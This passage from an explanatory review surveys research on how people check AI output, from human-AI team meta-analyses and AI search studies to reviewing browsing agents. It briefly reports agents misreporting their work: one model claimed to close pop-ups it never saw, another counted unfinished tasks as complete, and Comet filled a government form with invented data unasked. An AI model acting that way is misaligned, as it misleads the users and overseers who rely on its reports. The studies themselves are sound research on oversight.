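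The combined teams did worse by 0.23 than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment. They did better than people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. AI therefore helped people on average, but using only the stronger of the two would have given the best result.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern.

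| Combined teams compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer analysis covers 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The loss also depends on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

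The team's results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone outperformed the AI, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When the task was to classify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. The higher success rate of advanced Python programmers fits this explanation.

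These averages are not a good reason to stop reviewing AI output. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, usually after seeing the AI's suggestion. Someone reviewing a report or a program can also fix part of it. In tasks that involved creating something, the teams scored 0.19 above the better of the person and the AI, but the difference from zero was not significant. Skipping review also requires someone to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better, and to accept responsibility for unreviewed work. The analyses measured performance and do not show whether the teams needed less effort.

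### What tools could show reviewers

If reviewers often don't know where to look, tools could help by showing them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that developers of coding agents have concentrated on whether agents can finish tasks alone and neglected whether people can check the results. They propose measuring how verifiable an agent's output is by

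$$V = \mathbb{E}\,[A(s, y)],$$

where $s$ is the reviewer's judgement, $y$ is the true verdict and $A$ measures how well they agree. If $A$ is simple accuracy, the programmers who judged assertions would score about 0.61, since roughly half of the assertions were wrong. The measure has a weakness, though. A reviewer who accepted everything from an agent that was right 90% of the time would score 0.90 without checking anything, so developers would also need to report missed errors and false alarms separately.

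Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that tests, the usual way to check code, can add to the work. When the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests don't provide independent evidence. The user must also check whether the tests capture their intent, which the paper calls "a lateral shift, not reduction, in cognitive load". Tests still save work when people write down their requirements once and reuse them. Agents' changes also tend to be longer than the reference solutions in a standard benchmark, so reviewers have more to read.

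The paper proposes that tools should tailor what they show to the task and the user. For a program that processes data, this might be a short summary of the main steps, including what happens to missing values. For a web page, it would be the page itself. Agents could also let users intervene at important decisions, instead of only accepting or rejecting the finished work.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what a passed check establishes and point out which requirements nobody has tested. In the billing task, a note that no test included a refund would have shown the participant what to try. Such notes would address the most common failure in their study more directly than a general reminder to be careful. But the tool would have to identify the missing test correctly, and an agent that misunderstood the refund rule might also fail to flag that test as missing.

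Plain-language explanations look less promising. For most of the assertions, Kaufman and colleagues also showed the programmers an AI-written comment describing what the assertion checked. Compared with no comment, exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, and people took about 20 seconds longer with them. Comments that left out part of the condition lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. *AutoAnalysis* did find larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the studies differed in other ways that could account for this.

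In a small follow-up with ten programmers, assertions tended to be easier when people could compare each part with the task description. Placing each requirement next to the code that implements it may therefore help more than a fluent summary of the whole.

An AI can also write the review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of code. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they neither saved time nor became more confident. The reviews redirected their attention, so a tool that points to the wrong places could make serious errors harder to find. Wang, Yang and colleagues also leave open how much a tool can show before the effort of reading it impairs the reviewer's judgement.

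## Answers that AI gathers from the web: less searching, and what happens to checking

Many AI tools that search the web now cite sources in their answers, which is one of the simplest ways to show a reviewer where to look. One early system collected citations mainly so that the people judging its answers would not have to research every topic themselves.

### Why WebGPT had to collect references

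In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and the browser saved each quotation with its page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer from the question and its quotations.

The training relied on about 21,500 comparisons in which a person judged two answers to the same question. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of almost anything. To judge an answer from scratch, a person would have had to research the topic, which the researchers considered difficult and subjective. With the quotations in front of them, the judges only had to decide whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference.

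Judges took about 10 minutes to compare two answers, or 5 minutes per answer. People who used the same browser to research and write an answer themselves took about 15 minutes. Checking therefore seems to have taken about a third as long as doing the task, but the true fraction was probably higher. For most of the project, judges had to complete the full claim-by-claim assessment only 10% of the time. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than deciding whether one is good enough to use, and the judges agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

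The judges preferred the model's answers in 56% of comparisons with answers people had written using the browser. But they found subtle errors hard to spot, and the model's false statements typically arose when it paraphrased or combined its sources. Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

### Speed and accuracy against a search engine

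In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when they want to use an answer rather than grade it. They asked 90 people which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. They randomly assigned each person either a Bing-based search engine or a GPT-3.5-based AI search tool that gave no sources.

The AI usually got the first four comparisons right. The researchers chose the fifth because the AI tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

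| | Search engine | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per comparison | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four comparisons | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth comparison | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

When the AI was right, its users took half as long as users of the other tool and were just as accurate. On the fifth comparison, 27 of the 51 AI users chose the wrong car. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about a particular car or measurement. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all chose correctly, probably because they asked for the measurements one at a time. Users of the two tools rated their results about equally reliable, so the AI users seem not to have noticed the errors.

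Over the five comparisons, an AI user saved about 9 minutes and made roughly 0.46 more wrong choices. The time saved outweighed the extra errors only if a wrong choice did less harm than losing about 20 minutes, and buying the wrong delivery vehicle harms a business far more than that. If the AI got only one comparison in 50 wrong, the limit would rise to about 200 minutes.

People also make mistakes with search engines. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes an experiment in which 1,503 people in the US used either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or three theme parks. The ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. Among people choosing a theme park, 59% of ChatGPT users picked the best one, compared with 39% of Google users. But only 12% of the ChatGPT users visited another website,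 while 73% of the Google users did.

In this case, people who looked at fewer sources made better decisions. The two experiments are compatible because Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately included a question that the AI got wrong. Still, 41% of the ChatGPT users chose the wrong theme park, so opening another page might have helped some of them.

Spatharioti and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023. Current tools can read live web pages and would probably get the cargo space right, so the 47% figure is better evidence of how people treat a wrong answer than of how often they now receive one.

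### Less effort and thinner reasoning

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, measured cognitive load as well as results. They randomly assigned 91 students at a German university to use either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and did not search the web. The students had 20 minutes to find out whether a fictitious friend should worry about nanoparticles in mineral sunscreen. They then rated three kinds of load from 1 to 7:

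- intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material: 4.43 with Google and 3.16 with ChatGPT
- extraneous load, which comes from how the information is presented: 3.96 and 3.00
- germane load, which comes from connecting and making sense of the material: 4.79 and 3.14

Finally, the students wrote a recommendation without notes. The researchers counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as the risk of inhaling particles from a spray. The Google users averaged 1.87 points and the ChatGPT users 1.20. The count measures the breadth of an argument more than its quality, since a student who explained one point well would score lower than one who listed three. The two groups' recommendations did not differ significantly, with 24 of the 47 Google users and 28 of the 44 ChatGPT users supporting sunscreen with nanoparticles.

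Stadler and colleagues think that the ChatGPT users gave weaker justifications because they did less of the thinking that germane load represents. An exploratory analysis supports this, but the measure is ambiguous. In their example item from the germane scale, students rate whether it was difficult to connect the central content. A low rating could mean that ChatGPT made the connections easier to see, not that students made fewer of them.

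The fixed 20 minutes also hid any time saved, because students who had finished with ChatGPT still had to wait. And ChatGPT may simply have mentioned fewer of the seven points than the websites did.

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They found evidence that people gain shallower knowledge from an AI summary than from web search, even when the core facts are the same. They attribute this to the summary leaving people less to discover and combine for themselves.

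In an essay quoted in Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad writes that participants in one experiment could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked. Those who used an AI put less effort into the advice they then wrote, and their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 readers who did not know where the advice came from rated the AI users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy than advice based on web search.

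People with more at stake might have asked more questions. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, but that the results held for topics that mattered to them personally.

Shallower knowledge may not matter to someone who only wants to know which sunscreen to buy, but it matters more to a pharmacist who has to explain the choice to a customer. Shallower knowledge also makes checking harder, because a person who knows fewer of the relevant points is less likely to notice when an answer leaves one out.

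### How often people open the sources

Outside experiments, people rarely open the sources an AI cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary above the ordinary results.

| What users did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
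| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

There was no shortage of links to click, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google produced one for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8% of those with one or two. People who type a full question may want a short answer, which they can sometimes read on the results page even without a summary. Pew Research Center also had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some users will have seen a different page. It recorded only the first three links in each summary, so it could have missed some clicks.

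The records give little sign that people used the time they saved on searching to verify the summaries. If the summaries caused the whole drop in clicks on ordinary results, and everyone who stopped clicking on those had opened a cited source instead, the click rate for cited sources would have been about 7%. The low rate doesn't prove that people were careless, though. Someone who wonders how tall a mountain is has little reason to check the answer, and others may recognise an answer as right or check it elsewhere.

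People can also click less from a results page without exploring less of the web. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) suggests, from natural browsing data, that people who use language models each explore more, while their attention shifts to different parts of the web. But people can explore more widely without verifying an answer.

People check more when something prompts them to. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI search tool. For some of them, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the comparison where the AI tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked more probable figures in green. The improvement came mostly from people who saw a red figure and asked again.

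Asking again worked unusually well here because the researchers had given the AI the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that comparison. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, which would make the user more confident without improving the answer. Highlighting helps only if the model's confidence tends to be lower where it is wrong.

### What a citation lets a reader check

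Suppose an answer about sunscreen states that nanoparticles do not pass through healthy skin, and cites a health agency. To check the claim, the reader opens the cited page, finds the passage and compares the two. Because of the citation, the reader doesn't have to search for evidence, which is often the slowest part of checking.

The reader still has to open the cited page, because a citation alone is little evidence that the page supports the answer. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* mentions a 2026 study commissioned by The New York Times that found Google's AI summaries frequently gave answers their sources did not support.

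If the answer leaves out the risk of inhaling a spray, its citations may all be accurate, but none of them leads to the missing point. The reader would have to look for it separately. Stadler and colleagues could count missing points because nanotechnology experts had helped them draw up a list, but ordinary readers don't have such a list.

The choice of sources is similarly hard to check. A reader can judge whether a cited page looks trustworthy but cannot see any better pages the AI passed over. Nakano and colleagues recognised that their training rewarded the model for picking references that judges would find convincing, even if these did not fairly represent the evidence. The model also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. Someone who asks why nanoparticles are dangerous could therefore get an accurately cited list of dangers and never learn that the evidence is mixed.

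Other people can also influence the selection. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes earlier research on how hostile actors influenced chatbots by targeting topics with little authoritative information. On such a topic, three citations may be no better than one if the same group wrote all three pages.

These problems probably grow with the length of the answer. Some AI systems now spend many minutes reading websites and then write a report with dozens of citations. Researchers do not yet seem to have measured how long people take to verify these reports, so the WebGPT times are the closest available evidence. At 5 minutes per paragraph-length answer, checking a 30-paragraph report would take two and a half hours, compared with seven and a half hours to research and write it by hand.

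That would still save a lot of time for someone willing to spend two and a half hours checking. But the estimate may be too optimistic, because the WebGPT judges had the relevant quotations next to each answer. A reader given a link to a 40-page study has to find the right passage. The paragraphs of a report also depend on one another, so the reader has to judge whether the conclusion follows as well as whether each claim is true.

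A reader could check a sample of the claims instead. If 10% of them are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in ten random checks is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

If a reader checks ten randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the report's error rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A random sample helps a reader decide whether to trust the report at all, but someone about to act on it would do better to check the few claims on which the decision depends. Neither approach catches omissions, since a reader can only check what the report contains.

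### Effort saved, moved and not spent

When people search less, they may save effort by getting an equally good result with less total work. They may instead shift that effort to opening and comparing sources, or skip work that a good result required.

AI saved effort in the first four SUV comparisons. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which effort shifted instead. The researchers randomly assigned 96 vocational students to use AI only, web search only or both, told all of them to verify their answers, and tracked their eye movements.

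Students with only AI finished fastest and reported the lowest load, but they paid less attention to source evidence and made fewer attempts to cross-check. Students with only web search took longest. Students with both tools finished between the other two groups, but they spent the largest share of their viewing time on source evidence (27.9%) and scored highest on a similar follow-up task. They seem to have spent some of the time AI saved them on checking.

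This happened under an explicit instruction to verify, so it doesn't show that people would do the same on their own. Because the students kept their assigned tools for the follow-up task, the higher score may reflect the advantage of having two tools and isn't evidence that they had learned more.

On the fifth SUV comparison, many AI users made too little effort. Most of them sent a single query, which would have been safe if the AI had been right. Completion times and workload ratings would probably look the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so researchers also need to measure accuracy on questions that the AI gets wrong.

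IE University's *The Student Brain in the Age of Generative AI* explains a related distinction that psychologists draw. In cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a mental task, such as the arithmetic, but keep the final judgement. Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people hand over the judgement too. Someone who decides that an answer isn't important enough to check has still made a judgement, unlike someone who never considers whether it might be wrong.

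Skipping the check is riskier when the question is about voting. Before the US midterm elections, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on a test of seven AI tools commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR report, 13.9% of answers from October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

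Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit had compared answers from that interface with those from Claude's web version and found them similar.

Suppose a voter needs two minutes to look up a deadline on the election office's website, and looking it up always exposes a misleading answer. With an error rate of 5.9%, checking is worthwhile if being misled would be worse for the voter than losing about 34 minutes. Most people who intend to vote would presumably rather lose 34 minutes than miss the chance to vote.

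The official page that confirms the deadline would also have answered the original question, so a voter who checks the AI's answer saves almost nothing, except perhaps the trouble of finding the page. A voter who doesn't check saves two minutes but accepts a 1 in 17 chance of being misled. AI is also unreliable at helping voters find that page. The States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms often relied on crowdsourced websites, and criticised the platforms for failing to direct voters to official sources.

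## Agents that operate websites: the work of reviewing what they did

A voter can check a chatbot's answer about a deadline by looking it up. Besides answering, a browsing agent picks dates, ticks boxes and fills shopping carts on pages its user may never see, so the user has to review its actions as well as its answer.

Companies now offer such agents to consumers. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, chose OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus as prominent examples. It also included two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. However, most studies of how people review agents use research prototypes.

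### How a browsing agent works, and where its user can step in

One of these prototypes is Magentic-UI, which Microsoft Research released as open-source software. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe how it handles a task. A language model called the orchestrator writes a plan and gives each step to a component that browses, writes code or handles files. The browsing component clicks, types and scrolls, then returns a list of its actions and a screenshot. The orchestrator moves to the next step when it judges the current one complete, and it writes a new plan if the existing plan isn't working.

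The user can step in at five points:

- **Editing the plan.** Before the agent starts, someone who knows that only the manufacturer sells a certain laptop charger can tell it to skip Amazon.
- **Watching.** The interface shows the agent's browser live, next to a written trace.
- **Taking over.** The user can pick a different seat on a shuttle bus or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and then hand the browser back.
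- **Approving an action.** The agent always asks before actions such as uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. A click could be harmless or irreversible, so a second model judges whether to ask.
- **Reviewing the result.** At the end, the user can read a summary, go through the steps and screenshots, or ask questions.

Correcting a plan is easy because there is nothing to undo yet, but users can't foresee every choice the agent will face. They would see more of those choices if they watched the agent work, but few people want to. Most of those who tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running while they did something else, and one said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". Even an interface that holds people's interest may not help them follow what the agent does. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports that 16 people felt more involved in an agent's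 work with an experimental waiting screen than with an ordinary one, but their understanding of what the agent was doing did not improve significantly.

Occasional help can greatly improve an agent's results. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on a set of research questions, with a second language model playing the user and working from notes on how to solve each one. Magentic-UI's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help on only 10% of the questions. But the simulated user always had the right notes and was never busy with something else, so the test is weak evidence of how much effort a real person would need.

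### What people missed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people reviewing Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. No study included a group that did the tasks without an agent.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results below reflect the person and the agent together. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming each attempt is independent.

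| Task | Wrong final results | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's cart | 1 of 9 | 0% to 48% |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| Work out the savings from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | 52% to 98% |

The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. On the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll through the appetizer section. That section's heading was visible on the screen, so a careful reader could have noticed the agent had skipped it.

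In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. Two noticed that the agent had treated them as living outside Washington state, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

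Ticket prices also changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The researchers marked the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something else, so the count of ten wrong results is lenient.

The savings are four times the cost of one visit, minus the cost of the passes, so any error in a ticket price is multiplied by four. A $5 error in the child's ticket changes the answer by $20. If the agent picks a day when all three paying visitors get in for $5 less, the answer changes by $60.

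### What a trace can and can't reveal

The aquarium faults differ in how much the trace helps a reviewer.

| Fault | What the trace can show | What the family still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | The calculation | Redo the sum |
| Guessed youth price | That the price is an estimate, if the agent recorded this | Find the real price |
| Wrong residency | An empty box on the ticket page, if a screenshot includes it | Look up the resident prices |
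| Unsuitable day | The date the agent chose | Decide when to visit and look up those prices |
| Unofficial website | The web address | Repeat the search on the aquarium's website |

The arithmetic is the only fault the family can correct using just the trace. For the other faults, they can at best see from the trace that something is wrong, and then they have to redo part of the search. The trace shows nothing from pages the agent never opened. One participant in a later study said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

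Finding the useful parts of a trace takes work. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) analysed 96 recorded runs of web agents. The runs averaged about 12 steps, but only a quarter of the steps contained evidence for the answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation. Labelling the steps took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per run, though ordinary users would rarely read so closely.

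Links to the agent's sources are shorter but can lose important details. Suppose an agent looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit by setting a location, a student filter and a sort order. The link may open the same website without those settings, so the user would have to enter them again to see what the agent saw.

Zhang and colleagues' tool, HANSEL, picks out the pages that support the answer and reopens them with the settings in place. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong city can correct it on the spot. In a study with 14 participants, the tool reduced the time and perceived effort of verification. That comparison covered only tasks that people completed correctly, so it doesn't show what happened when they were misled. HANSEL also missed about one in seven pages that contained evidence.

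A trace can also be false, as with the missing item in the restaurant cart. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) asked users to judge agents' work step by step on tasks the users had submitted. One model, DeepSeek-R1, consistently reported closing pop-up banners when it had not. It could not process images, so it could not see the banners. A reviewer with only its written account would have had no reason to doubt it.

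### Three shorter traces

Participants in the first aquarium study found the trace long and repetitive. For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions in order
- **Citation:** a short explanation of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots
- **Specification:** a checklist of what a correct answer requires, followed by the assumptions the agent made

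For the aquarium task, the requirements would include using the right number of visits, and the assumptions would include non-resident prices. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and left the full trace available.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three finished answers with each design. Two of the three answers were wrong. Participants could also reply that there was not enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

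| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% intervals would run from 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification. Each design also had different tasks, so the specification's may have been easier. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often.

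Still, participants' explanations suggest why a flowchart might do badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and some compared it with what they would have done themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still guess a price. In the aquarium task, the plan is to find the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract, and it is the same whether the agent reads the youth price on the official page or makes it up.

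A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. If nine out of ten correct runs and nine out of ten wrong runs follow a sensible plan, seeing a sensible plan doesn't change the odds. An absurd plan is much more informative, so checking the plan does catch some errors, which may be why it feels useful.

Screenshots could mislead people in a similar way. Some participants trusted an answer because it came with evidence, without opening all the screenshots. Others wanted to know what the agent had failed to find, which is easy to overlook in a diagram of completed actions. One of them preferred the specification because it was the only design that listed this missing information.

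### Quicker checks that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshots, and symbols marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

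| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' $g$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new interface seems to have helped people find errors faster, but the interval for that effect includes zero. The increase in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported, though its interval almost reaches zero.

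The small difference in accuracy came from how participants judged correct answers. The published averages imply that they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one.

Participants often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the green check marks made people overconfident. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist did too. The checklist can help a reader find the right passage, but its marks aren't independent evidence.

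Many participants checked answers by redoing the task in the browser, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy between the interfaces. Some said they would not make that effort in everyday life. An interface that is no better than an ordinary trace for a diligent reviewer could still help a hurried one, or mislead them further.

### When the standard changes during the task

People often have no fixed standard for a wrong answer when they start, although the discussion so far has assumed one. In the first study, some participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they saw the output. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough".

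These changes are reasonable, since people who browse by hand also learn what is available and adjust their plans, often without noticing. When an agent does the browsing, the user learns about the options later, if at all, and has to explain any change of plan to the agent. Magentic-UI didn't always follow such changes. Participants wanted to return to an earlier step, change one choice and continue from there instead of starting over.

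The agent's defaults could also depend on a website's layout. Magentic-UI consistently treated the user as a Washington resident on the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which lists all prices on one page, but as a non-resident on the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box. A family using the agent to compare the two attractions would therefore have compared the museum's resident prices with the aquarium's non-resident prices.

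Asking about residency would have prevented this. Participants generally welcomed such questions, and some wanted the agent to ask several at once. But an agent that asked about every small decision would soon become a burden, so it makes sense to ask about choices that change the result and list the rest as assumptions. If "non-resident prices" appeared on that list, it would be wrong for a family that lives in Seattle but correct for one visiting from Oregon, and no automatic check of the trace could distinguish the two cases without information about where the family lives.

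People also disagree about how good a result has to be. When new reviewers compared pairs of agents on 25 of the BrowserArena tasks, their majority verdict matched the original user's only 63% of the time. They disagreed mostly about whether the difference between two agents mattered or should be called a tie. When the researchers left ties out, the match rose to 100%.

### People for whom browsing is slow

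Agents have more to offer people who find browsing difficult. Blind people commonly use screen readers, which read a page aloud one element at a time. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) found that blind and low-vision users averaged 211 seconds per computer task, 2.28 times as long as sighted users. They also repeated actions to confirm that they had worked. In the break-even formula, doing the task by hand takes them more effort, but so does checking the agent's work.

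In *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a browsing agent for a week on everyday tasks such as shopping and scheduling. In follow-up sessions, they completed 40% of a set of tasks with the agent and 25% with a screen reader alone. They took 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 seconds without it. This time saving is much larger than in most experiments with AI tools, but it comes from only four people, who still didn't complete most tasks with the agent.

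The agent was fast largely because it made choices without consulting participants. When several options, such as equally cheap flavours of sparkling water, fitted a request, it picked one without mentioning the others. In 95% of these cases, participants never realised there had been a choice. During the week of everyday use, the agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 were. Another 182 went wrong because the request was incomplete or several options fitted it, and the agent did not ask for clarification.

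Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user's preference is unclear. Ten blind or low-vision people compared it with OpenAI's Operator and a simpler agent.

| | Simpler agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Average number of tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

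Morae's pauses added about 43 seconds compared with Operator, and all ten participants preferred Morae. Nobody in this comparison did the tasks without an agent. The extra time is a drawback only if the user would have got the right result without the pauses, and users of the faster agents often did not get the right result.

Newer products have some of the same faults. In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) observed a low-vision engineer using Perplexity's Comet in May 2026. He found Comet fluid and flexible, but it filled in a government form with invented data without asking him, and on a shopping site it chose a product option without telling him there was a choice. It also gave no audible sign that it was working, so a blind user might not have known whether to wait. The study had only one participant, but such errors would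 concern anyone who uses an agent to fill in forms.

When an agent stops partway through a task, the user also has to find out what is left to do. It may have changed the font but not the font size, for example. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week study in which eight blind people used an agent running on GPT-5 to operate desktop programs. The agent completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and stopped partway through another 34%. Some participants kept the agent away from banking and personal documents, and they wanted it to ask before taking steps that were hard to undo.

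Several of them also wanted explanations so that they could do the task themselves next time. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes a tool that works this way, guiding screen-reader users through unfamiliar tasks instead of taking over. Participants completed an average of 1.5 of 2 tasks with it and 0.5 with their usual tools, and they rated their workload lower with it. Their usual tools often included AI chatbots, so the study compared different kinds of help. The results suggest that an agent can make a task easier without doing all of it.

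### Less work or different work?

A study can show that an agent reduces work only if people also do the same tasks unaided. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison for browsing. Its agent proposes each step and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. Three of the researchers tried it on 27 tasks.

| | Tasks completed | Steps by the person | Steps by the agent |
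|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |
| Agent alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person and agent | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |

The person took almost nine fewer steps per task when working with the agent. But only actions such as clicks count as steps, not reading the agent's proposals. Someone who read every proposal would have replaced about nine actions with six checks, and the study did not measure whether this took less time or effort. With a much weaker model as the agent, the person still took 4.2 steps and the success rate fell to 81%, below that of people working alone.

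The best evidence on effort comes from *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 30 people solved arithmetic problems while a list of scores also had to be entered into a spreadsheet. In some sessions, participants did both jobs. In others, an agent filled in the spreadsheet, making deliberate errors that participants had to catch. Their NASA-TLX workload score was 63.8 when they worked alone and between 53.0 and 56.5 with the agent, depending on how it displayed its progress.

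Participants switched between the two jobs about 12 or 13 times in each eight-minute session, and one said that "monitoring becomes an extra task". Their total workload still fell, probably because typing in scores is tedious and checking them against a list is easy. In one of the three versions, which showed text updates in a small window, people did not score significantly better than when they worked alone. Browsing usually involves more judgement than copying scores, so the saving may be smaller there.

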